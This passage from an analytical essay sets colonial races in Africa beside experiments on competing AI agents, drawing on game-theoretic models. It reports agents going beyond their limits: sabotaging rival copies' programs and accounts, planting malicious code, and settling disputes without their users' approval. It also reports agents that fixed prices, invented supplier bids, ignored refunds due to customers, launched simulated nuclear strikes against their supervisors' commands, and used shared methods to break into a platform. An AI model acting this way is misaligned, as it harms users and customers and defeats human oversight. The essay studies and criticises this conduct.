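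A direct test would start from expeditions instead of acquisitions. It would list every expedition that a European government, company or ruler sent into the African interior between, say, 1880 and 1900, including those that turned back or took nothing. For each one, a researcher would record what the orders allowed, whether a rival was in reach and when the leader learned of it. Separately, the researcher would record whether the leader exceeded his orders, how soon he acted, whom he attacked and whether his principal accepted the result. The date the leader learned of the rival is especially important because it lets the researcher compare the same man's conduct before and after the news. Peters was shooting porters before he read Jackson's letters, and a researcher who only compared contested with uncontested expeditions would wrongly attribute those shootings to the rival.

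Such a list would still have a problem, because rivals tended to go after the same valuable places that attracted ambitious officers. Boundary agreements partly avoid this problem. When two governments divided a region, their competition there ended on a known date, while the land and often the officers stayed the same. If competition had been causing the violence, it should have decreased afterwards. But in Katanga and Buganda, European officers went on using or threatening force after such agreements.

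## Models of why a rival makes an agent act sooner

Neither the case histories nor Anderson's count can show what an agent would have done without a rival. This is easy to work out in a formal model, because its author can remove the rival and change nothing else. But the result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, some of which fit the Scramble badly.

### A prize that gets cheaper

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. The cost of adopting falls over time, so each firm would like to wait, but the first adopter gains more than the second. Colonial agents in Africa faced a similar choice. Better maps, steamers and railways made expeditions cheaper each year, but an agent who waited might be shut out by a rival's treaty.

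Suppose a territory is worth 100 to whoever claims it. Claiming it costs 90 in year 0, and the cost falls by 20 a year to 10 in year 4, where it stays. Waiting does not reduce the territory's value. A government with no competitor therefore claims it in year 4 and nets 90.

Now suppose there is a second government, and the first to claim takes everything. If one government plans to claim in year 4, the other can claim in year 3 and net 70. The first would then do better to claim in year 2 and net 50, and so on back to year 0, when the winner nets only 10. Neither would claim a year earlier, because that would cost 110, more than the territory is worth. The rivalry has brought the claim forward by four years and cut the gain from 90 to 10, although nobody has disobeyed an order or misjudged anything.

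The example assumes that one side has the better road and wins if both set out in the same year, that the loser turns back at no cost, and that the two sides can move only once a year. If a coin toss decided ties, both sides could wait until year 1, because an even chance of gaining 30 is better than a certain 10. If they could move on any day, the claim would come six months before year 0, when the cost is 100 and the winner gains nothing.

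Fudenberg and Tirole proved a more general version of this for two firms. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) explains that, in their result, the first firm adopts so early that neither firm cares whether it goes first or second. The result does not always hold for more than two firms.

In their model, the second firm still gets something. Suppose the government that loses the race in our example receives land elsewhere worth 40. Claiming in year 1 would net only 30, so both governments would rather lose than claim that early, and the claim comes in year 2. Britain and France made a settlement of this kind in Borgu, where each gave up a town it had reached first. Governments that expect such a settlement have less reason to hurry.

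Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can wait and adopt late together if the gain from going first is small enough. According to Steg, adopting late together must be worth at least as much to each firm as going first at any earlier date. The French expected to win the race to the Nile in 1894, so they had little to gain from the British proposal that both sides halt.

A lead can also end a race. In Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an arbitrarily small head start can make the other firm give up, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. In Africa, an expedition that was behind could usually overtake its rival, because porters deserted and expedition leaders fell ill or went off to shoot elephants, as Jackson did while Peters passed him with a much smaller party. The expedition behind therefore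 had good reason to keep going, and the one in front could not safely slow down.

The colonial cases fit the model least well on information. Fudenberg and Tirole's firms see at once when a competitor has moved, and can respond. In Reinganum's earlier paper, *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), firms fix their dates in advance, so a rival can't hurry them by threatening to go first. Colonial governments were somewhere in between, because their orders took months to change and their news was often wrong. Neither model includes false alarms, such as the one that made the French hurry to reach the Nile before Colvile, who wasn't coming.

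### What the agent gains and what he risks

Now suppose each government, instead of acting for itself, sends an agent who cares about his government's net gain but also receives a private reward worth 15, such as a medal, a promotion or fame, if he makes the claim. A year before year 0, the government would lose 10 on the claim, but the agent would come out 5 ahead. He goes, because the other side's agent will go if he does not. Two years before year 0, the cost is 130, and even the agent would rather stay at home. The private reward therefore brings the claim forward by one more year and turns the government's small gain into a loss.

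The same reward would not hurry an agent who had no competitor. He comes out 25 ahead if he claims in year 0 and 105 ahead if he claims in year 4, so he waits exactly as long as his government would. He gets the reward of 15 whenever he claims, so it affects his timing only if someone else might take it first.

This depends on the reward lasting. An officer whose posting ends after year 1 would claim in year 1 even with no rival, because he would get 45 instead of nothing. His government would net 30 instead of 90. Peters's first journey, in 1884, looks more like this case than a race, since the pressure to hurry came from his own society. Because a deadline and a rival can produce the same haste, a historian who knows only the dates could easily confuse the two.

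The example also assumes that the agent minds his principal's costs as much as the principal does. An agent who cared only about the reward would race for the territory however high those costs were. This could happen with AI agents too. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that AI agents can hide both what they do and what they know from whoever gives them tasks, and that their goals can diverge from the task. It calls the resulting shortfall agency loss. In one of its illustrations, an employer cannot see how hard a gold miner works, so the remedy is a bonus for finding gold. A bonus for claiming territory would also make a colonial agent work harder, but in a race it would be the private reward that makes him leave too early.

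Fear of war makes an agent act later, if the agent shares it. Suppose that claiming the territory brings a one-in-five chance of a war that would cost the claimant 100, for an expected cost of 20. Two governments racing each other without agents would now wait until year 1, since claiming in year 0 would lose them 10 on average. Agents who bear none of the war cost still go a year before year 0, and the winner's government loses 30. If both agents bear half of it, going a year before year 0 leaves them 5 worse off than staying at home, so they wait until year 0. Any share above a quarter has this effect. Even agents who bear the whole cost go in year 0 rather than year 1, because their private reward still makes it worthwhile.

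Restraint on one side may not be enough. If only the side with the better road makes its agent share the war cost, the other side's agent claims the territory a year before year 0, so the careful government loses the territory without delaying the claim.

In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli built a more general model of leaders who do not bear the full costs of fighting. They define a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from a war divided by his share of the costs. If two equally rich countries have even odds of winning, a war costs each of them 10 percent of its wealth, and the winner takes 20 percent of the loser's, then a leader with equal shares of the gains and costs would not want the war. By their formula, he would want it if his share of the gains were more than twice his share of the costs. Bias can also be below one, for example when a politician expects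 to lose office after a defeat.

A colonial officer's bias depended on whom he might fight. Marchand, who was heavily outnumbered, would have been among the first to die in a clash at Fashoda, although most of the harm from a naval war would have fallen on people in Europe. An officer usually risked much less against villagers with few guns. This may partly explain why officers who were careful with each other were so violent towards Africans.

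### Choosing an aggressive agent

A principal may also want an agent more aggressive than itself. A threat that a government would not want to carry out becomes believable if the government lets someone who would want to carry it out make the decision. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, gave an example in 1960, the "conspicuous delegation of authority to a military commander of known motivation".

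Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied the idea to business. A firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Entry pays only if the monopolist does not fight it, and once the newcomer is in, the monopolist earns more by giving way. A monopolist run by a profit-maximizer therefore can't deter the newcomer. But if its manager is known to enjoy a fight, the newcomer stays out and the monopolist keeps its profits.

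The same thing happens when two firms choose how much to produce. Suppose the profit per unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. With ordinary managers, each firm produces 4 units and earns 4 on each. Now let one owner publicly promise her manager a bonus of 3 for every unit sold. He expands to 6 units, and the other firm's best response is to cut back to 3. The table shows profits before bonuses, assuming the owner can recover the bonus by lowering the manager's salary.

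| Bonus per unit sold | Units produced | Earned per unit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 at one firm | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 at both firms | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

The second owner earns more by offering a bonus too. When each owner chooses her best bonus given the other's, both offer 2.4 and earn less than if neither had offered one, but either would earn even less if she alone dropped her bonus. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found this pattern for firms that compete on quantity. They also found that owners distort their managers' incentives less when costs are uncertain.

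The bonus has to be public. If the other firm did not know about it and kept producing 4 units, the manager with the bonus of 3 would produce 5.5 and his firm would earn 13.75 instead of 16.

When firms compete on price, owners want the opposite kind of manager. A firm that expects its competitor to produce more will usually produce less, but a firm that expects its competitor to charge less will usually charge less too. An aggressive manager then only provokes a price war, while one who is known to keep prices up encourages the other firm to do the same. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus the other firm's price. With ordinary managers, both firms charge 4 and earn 32. If both owners choose the managers that maximize their profits, prices rise to about 4.36 and profits to about 33.3. Sklivas (1987) found that delegation moves price competitors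 towards collusion and quantity competitors towards perfect competition. This difference also matters for AI agents that collude on price.

Whether a government gains from sending an aggressive agent therefore depends on whether its rival gives way to him or matches him. Colonial governments did both. France gave way at Fashoda, but in Borgu Chamberlain answered French posts with British ones. A government that sent an aggressive officer could not be sure which response it would get.

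These models assume that a government cannot easily overrule its agent, which was very realistic when mail was slow and the officer was months away. They also assume that the rival knows the agent's character or his orders, which fits less well. Stairs's permission to fight a British party might have deterred one, but Moloney made it public only in 1893. Chamberlain's policy in Borgu was much more visible, but the officer he put in command was more cautious than Chamberlain. None of the colonial cases clearly shows a government choosing a reckless agent to frighten a rival.

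Jackson and Morelli found that countries face a similar temptation. If countries can pay each other to keep the peace, at least one will choose a biased leader, because others will pay more to avoid a war with him. But war can follow when a country chooses its leader before it knows how strong its opponent will be.

A principal who picks an agent because he will go too far has in effect authorized him to do so, even if the written orders are moderate. The same would be true of a company that deployed an AI agent because the agent was known never to back down. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that aligning each AI agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. They suggest exploring several remedies, including limiting AI agents' power to commit themselves and keeping humans in the loop. Both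 of these would weaken the threat that makes an aggressive agent valuable to its principal.

### Fear that feeds on itself

In the models so far, both sides want something that only one can have. The spiral model, which Jervis (1976) described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, shows how states that want only to be safe can still come into conflict. One state does something to protect itself, others feel less secure and respond, and each assumes the worst about the others. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article by Charles Glaser, calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe.

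Whether a spiral levels off depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose each of two garrisons keeps 100 men plus half as many as the other has. Starting from 100 each, they grow to 150, then 175, and level off at 200. If each instead keeps 100 men plus as many as the other has, they never stop growing.

Some scholars use the word "spiral" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, from the same source, describes a spiral in which one side punishes the other, believing this will make it behave better. The other side becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, and the first concludes that it was too mild. The deterrence model describes the opposite mistake. One side makes a concession to calm the other, but the other takes it for weakness, demands more and ignores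 the next warning. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor, and most dangerous against a state that thinks its claims are legitimate.

Fashoda partly fits both models. Grey warned France in 1895, but his own government softened the warning within days. This looks like a failure of deterrence, though Delcassé was already promoting a Nile expedition and might have ignored a firmer warning too. The events of October 1898 were closer to a spiral, until the French backed down from a war they did not expect to win.

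The posts in Borgu are the best example of each side responding to the other's moves on the ground. Elsewhere in the Scramble, fear of a rival often made people act, but the rival did not respond because he was not there, as when Stairs prepared to fight Thomson. The spiral model assumes that both sides want only security, which fits poorly even in Borgu, since both governments also wanted territory.

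Jervis returned to the subject two years later in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. According to Glaser, Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In Africa they usually could not, because a post that protected one country's claim also blocked its rival's route. A cautious government and a greedy one would have built it in the same place.

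In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst at some intermediate point, and their welfare rises again as attacking becomes easier still. This result contradicts the usual view that states are worse off when attacking is easier because they arm more and strike first.

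### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

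A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values another team's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for another to succeed, and at 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. More enmity always raises the risk of disaster. The risk always falls when skill matters more, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

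They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own) with teams that know only their own and teams that know everybody's. For an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

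Information is dangerous here because a team that knows a rival is close behind may cut safety to stay ahead. Suppose everyone knows that the best team leads the second by 0.3. If the leader were completely safe, the second team could overtake it by cutting its safety to just under 0.7. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3. The second team could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain and leave it no better off than if it lost. So the better team still wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. Teams that know nobody's capability cannot react to a narrow gap like this.

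Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but making every team's capability public does not always produce the highest risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if every team's capability is public. Adding more teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

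The model's finding about information does not mean that ignorance made the colonial races safer, because every team in the model knows how many competitors it has and that they are all racing. Colonial agents were often unsure whether they had a competitor at all. Stairs, for example, would have been calmer if he had known where Thomson was.

The model assumes that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else, which is the only reason its teams take any precautions. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits the Scramble worst. An expedition that burned villages or seized food along its route usually suffered little for it. If a disaster harmed only others, a team in this model would have no reason to be careful even without a competitor, so a rival could not make the team any less careful.

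## Experiments that set AI models against each other

Researchers can repeat a contest between AI models hundreds of times, which nobody can do with the race for Katanga. To measure how competition changes an agent's behaviour, they would have to give it the same task with and without a rival. Most experiments so far have only tested agents with a rival, so they show how AI agents behave in a contest but not how much of that behaviour the contest caused.

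### Three copies of one model on a shared server

The experiment that looks most like a colonial race is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and told each copy to rewrite a program on a fourth machine, which they shared, in a new programming language. Each copy was given a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, so they could not all succeed. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

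All of the models quickly mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction, when the others were only following orders like their own. The obstruction became deliberate once the models began to retaliate. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and planted malicious code, some of which copied itself or passed for another agent's work. Jervis's spiral model fits this conflict better than it fits most of the Scramble, because here the hostility grew out of a misunderstanding.

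Much of this was overreach, because an order to rewrite a program does not authorize an agent to lock colleagues out of a server. Some of the agents considered whether they should lock the others out. One copy of a model called Mythos Preview wrote that doing so would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but that the alternative might be an endless fight that left the server unusable. The damage harmed no one outside the experiment, because no one else depended on the program.

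Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to settle the matter. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its 120 runs.

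That figure leaves out what happened before the runs ended, much as the Anglo-French convention of 1898 leaves out the five engagements the French had fought to take Nikki. In some runs, one copy of Mythos 5 locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often succeeded in locking others out before they looked for a better solution, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

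In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents apologized to each other in notes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Marchand and Kitchener similarly left the dispute over Fashoda to their governments.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to hold a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When it won, the Go and TypeScript agents handed the program over and abandoned their users' instructions.

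A truce like this is also overreach, because no user had authorized an agent to stake the whole job on a contest. Unlike Marchand, who would not leave Fashoda without orders, these agents gave up their jobs without any. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) comments on the experiment. In the agents' defence, the users' orders conflicted, so at least two users were bound to be disappointed, and a speed test is a better way to choose a program than a lockout. But the users should have made that choice, and agents that can send each other proposals can usually ask their users.

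### A rival or just an obstacle

Anthropic reports no runs with a single agent. Removing the other two agents would not have shown much, because a lone agent has nobody to lock out. A more useful test would replace the rivals with an obstacle that isn't an agent, such as an automatic backup that keeps restoring the old Python program. If the agent disabled the backup as readily as it disabled a colleague's account, being blocked would explain its behaviour, and competition would add little to the explanation.

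Agents can react badly to an obstacle that is not a competitor. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. The agent had no competitor, and neither did Peters when his company's stations became notorious for their cruelty.

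Another of Anthropic's experiments hints that conflicting orders matter too. Teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. They worked badly, but Anthropic mentions no sabotage. Copies of the older models proposed hundreds of changes that clashed with each other and then abandoned them, while most of the newer ones avoided clashes by keeping to their own files. The comparison is loose because the task and the number of agents were different, but it suggests that sharing a project is not enough by itself to make agents fight.

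### Competitors that fix prices

Agents may also stop competing with each other. In another experiment, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximize its own profit.

Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 90 customers each buy one unit from whoever is cheapest. If all three sellers charge 15, each sells 30 units and earns 150. A seller who cuts the price to 14.99 gets every customer and earns about 449, until the others respond. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about 10 and nobody earns anything. Each seller therefore wants the others to keep their prices up, but is tempted to undercut them even after agreeing not to.

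When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even without a channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it, since sellers who compete hard also end up charging the same. The better test is how far the price stayed above 10, and Anthropic does not give that figure.

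Collusion harms customers and benefits the sellers' owners, which is why, in the models of delegation, owners who compete on price prefer managers known to keep prices up. Agreements to collude are illegal in most market economies, so a company could hardly order its agent to make one. But it might welcome the profits and not ask how the agent had earned them, as some colonial governments preferred not to know what their officers were doing.

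Anthropic's main explanation for the price-fixing is that copies of a model in the same position tend to make the same choice. It does not trace the behavior to any particular part of the models' training. It also says developers mostly test agents on following users' instructions, so the agents have little experience of others who might exploit them. That may help explain why the agents are too trusting, but it does not explain why they collude.

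### Vending machines with and without competitors

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents with a simulated vending-machine business that has a solo and a competitive version. In the solo version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a machine for a simulated year. It haggles with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, says one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other.

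In a round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI competed with Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They knew that they were all AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which was which. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. One cent is enough to win any customer who buys the cheapest drink. Firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model undercut each other on dates instead of prices, each planning to move just before the other.

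Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also misbehaved, inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with its competitors and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

TechRepublic and *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) both say that Opus 5 made $11,182 in the competition. This seems to be a mistake, since TechFeed gives almost the same figure as Opus 5's average over five solo runs. If TechFeed is right, Opus 5 earned over a third less when it had competitors. The mix-up also makes it hard to tell from these reports whether all of the misconduct took place in the competition.

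*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a trade report, says that models misbehave more in the Arena than in the solo version. This is plausible, but partly true by definition, because some offences, such as price-fixing, require a competitor. A fairer comparison would count only offences that are possible in both versions, such as lying to a supplier or refusing a refund that is due. If the same model committed these more often per run in the Arena, competition would be the likely cause. Andon Labs is well placed to publish such a count.

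The tendency to collude has also risen and fallen from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena early in 2026, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models and also made less money. Claude Fable 5 followed weeks later. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to start a price agreement when competing with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier to dictate that competitor's prices.

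Anthropic released all of these models within a few months, and the task stayed much the same, so something in how it trained them probably made the difference. Andon Labs' results do not show what that was, but they suggest a problem for buyers. A company that chose its agent by profit would have passed over Opus 4.8, the better-behaved model, without asking for a dishonest one.

### Models that play heads of state

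Other researchers have had AI models play the leaders of countries in a crisis. A model in this role has no government above it whose orders it could exceed, so these games can show escalation but not overreach. We can learn more from them about ministers like Salisbury and Delcassé than about delegated agents like Marchand.

In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight copies of a model each govern a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and choose up to three of 26 other actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three starting situations, one neutral, one beginning with an invasion and one with a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times.

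They scored each action by severity. A conciliatory step counted as −2, posturing as 4, violence as 28 and a nuclear strike as 60, so one nuclear strike outweighed 29 conciliatory steps. In the neutral situation, the average daily score per country under GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Under every model, the countries built up their armed forces, although disarming was an option and had benefits in the game.

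Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral situation, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. But a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose them about 7 percent of the time. One of its explanations ended, "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison is better evidence that training affects such behaviour than the vending-machine results are, because the two versions of GPT-4 were closely related. However, the version without this training also saw less of the game's history and was generally erratic.

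All five models are long out of date. The design also could not isolate the effect of competition, because even the neutral scenario, which had no opening attack, had eight countries, and Rivera and colleagues had given some of them conflicting aims.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much harsher game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

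On each turn, a leader assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

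At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one threatened all-out nuclear war in 16. No model chose any of the eight ways of giving ground, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its original position, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent back off only a quarter of the time.

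One of the seven scenarios closely resembles the Scramble. Two states compete for the last accessible deposits of rare minerals, and after 15 turns the whole mining concession goes to the side with "effective control" of more land. GPT-5.2 played this scenario twice against other models, and both times it escalated to using nuclear weapons and won.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. It faced a rival in both kinds of scenario, so the presence of a rival cannot explain the change. The deadline might, just as a colonial officer near the end of his posting had a reason to hurry even without a competitor. But Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. One told the leader that failing to strike first meant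 "certain destruction", which would be alarming even without a deadline.

### Criticisms of the nuclear games

Some of the aggression is explained by the rules, which rewarded escalation. A leader who gave ground would lose territory, and Payne's game had no voters, allies or fallout to outweigh the benefits of winning. The models that escalated may therefore just have been playing the game well.

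A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes another rule. When a leader chose any nuclear option, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe, never a milder one. The game made 46 such replacements. Three games included an all-out nuclear attack, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the rule escalated it. The post also objects that Payne included these accidents in his totals for each model. The criticism is fair, although GPT-5.2's own choices in those two games were already extreme. In one it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, and in the other a final warning before an all-out attack.

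Payne says the accidents in his game represent miscommunication, technical failure and "unauthorized action". Overreach therefore occurs in the game only as a random event that always makes things worse. Real colonial agents were less predictable, and some, like Kitchener, used their discretion to keep the peace.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object mainly to how commentators interpreted the games. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, so it is a "category error" to treat a game between AI models as evidence of how people would behave. They are not surprised that the models escalated. Most published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Training on these texts gives a model very little material about how to accept a defeat.

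If this explanation is right, the results are less relevant to AI agents in ordinary business, where the texts are different, but still relevant to armed forces, whose models would have been trained on the same books. Payne also suggests that GPT-5.2 behaved as it did because training on human ratings gave it a strong preference for restraint that only the threat of certain defeat could overcome. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

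### Adding rivals and taking them away

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of competition by varying the number of rivals. In each round, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the others do nothing, second best if there is peace, third best if everyone attacks, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, 20 with each of four models, and stopped each game after ten rounds if nobody had attacked.

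Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if each agent is no more likely to attack than before, because one attack is enough to start a war. The last column of the table therefore gives the share of all agents that attacked, calculated from Chupilkin's counts of attackers in each war.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents | 81% | 62% |
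| Two agents who can send messages | 43% | 26% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 83% |

Individual agents became more aggressive when they had a second rival. The clearest case is Anthropic's Sonnet model, which never went to war in 20 two-agent games but did in 6 of 20 three-agent games. Nearly all the wars in two-agent games began in the first round, before either agent had provoked the other. Many agents explained that they were attacking preemptively, to avoid being attacked.

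Knowing when the game would end had an even larger effect than a second rival. This fits game theory. In the last round there is no future peace to protect, so both sides should attack. That leaves no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Exchanging messages helped, even though the messages weren't binding. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that anyone who meant to attack should announce it a round in advance. Kitchener's note to Marchand had much the same purpose.

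Chupilkin compares having one rival with having two, but a first rival might change the behavior of a colonial officer or a company's agent more than a second would. His game can't test that, because an agent on its own would have nobody to attack.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opposing model. Each advised a real state in several versions of 76 crises, choosing between no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. So some models recommend nuclear threats fairly often even without an AI opponent.

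The difference between these figures and Payne's does not isolate the effect of competition, because the crises in the benchmark also have opponents, though only in the text, and the models had five options instead of 30. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. A single game between two models, like each of Payne's, may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if they played it again.

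The answers also depended on the principal. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, described in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the scenario's wording emphasized coercion, though Claude Opus 4.7 changed very little.

An adviser is closer to a delegated agent than a head of state is, but it cannot overreach just by giving bad advice. To overreach, a model needs both orders and the power to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment of this kind. Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in simulated settings and found that models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, which is a clear case of overreach. To learn whether a rival makes overreach more likely, researchers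 would have to run the same test with enemy forces closing in and again with no enemy in reach.

### Copies of one model and agents of rival firms

The agents in many of these experiments were copies of a single model, including Anthropic's three agents on the server, Rivera and colleagues' eight countries and the players in Chupilkin's games. Competing firms will often use different models, and will certainly give them different instructions and information.

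Copies of a model tend to think alike. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name. This similarity can make competition worse. In another experiment, agents that had no way to coordinate competed for time on a shared system, and each kept sending requests to get its jobs in first. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a repeated game where they could have cooperated, the copies all betrayed each other in the same round.

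Thinking alike may also make it easier to agree. When one copy of Mythos 5 offers a truce, the other two are likely to find the offer reasonable, so its 98 percent result may not carry over to a dispute with another company's model. Sol's price agreement with models from two other companies ended when Sol first cut its price. Agreement can also be bad for outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 used methods that other agents had shared with them.

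Payne's games between copies of the same model show how much the outcome depends on the model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns in a dispute in the only one of the 21 games without nuclear use. The game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. However, each model played itself only once, and in different scenarios.

The agents on Anthropic's server could also ask for a human to step in, and whoever ran the server could have settled the dispute by picking a language. Agents of competing firms would have no common superior to do this. Each could ask only its own firm, as Marchand could ask only his government in Paris.

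## Automated rivals in real markets and networks

Programs owned by competing firms have interacted in real markets for years, with no common superior and often with nobody watching. Most were much simpler than today's AI agents. They set prices or traded shares by fixed rules or rules learned from data, and none could have locked a competitor out of a server. But their owners had real money at stake, and outsiders could sometimes record every move.

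### Two booksellers on Amazon

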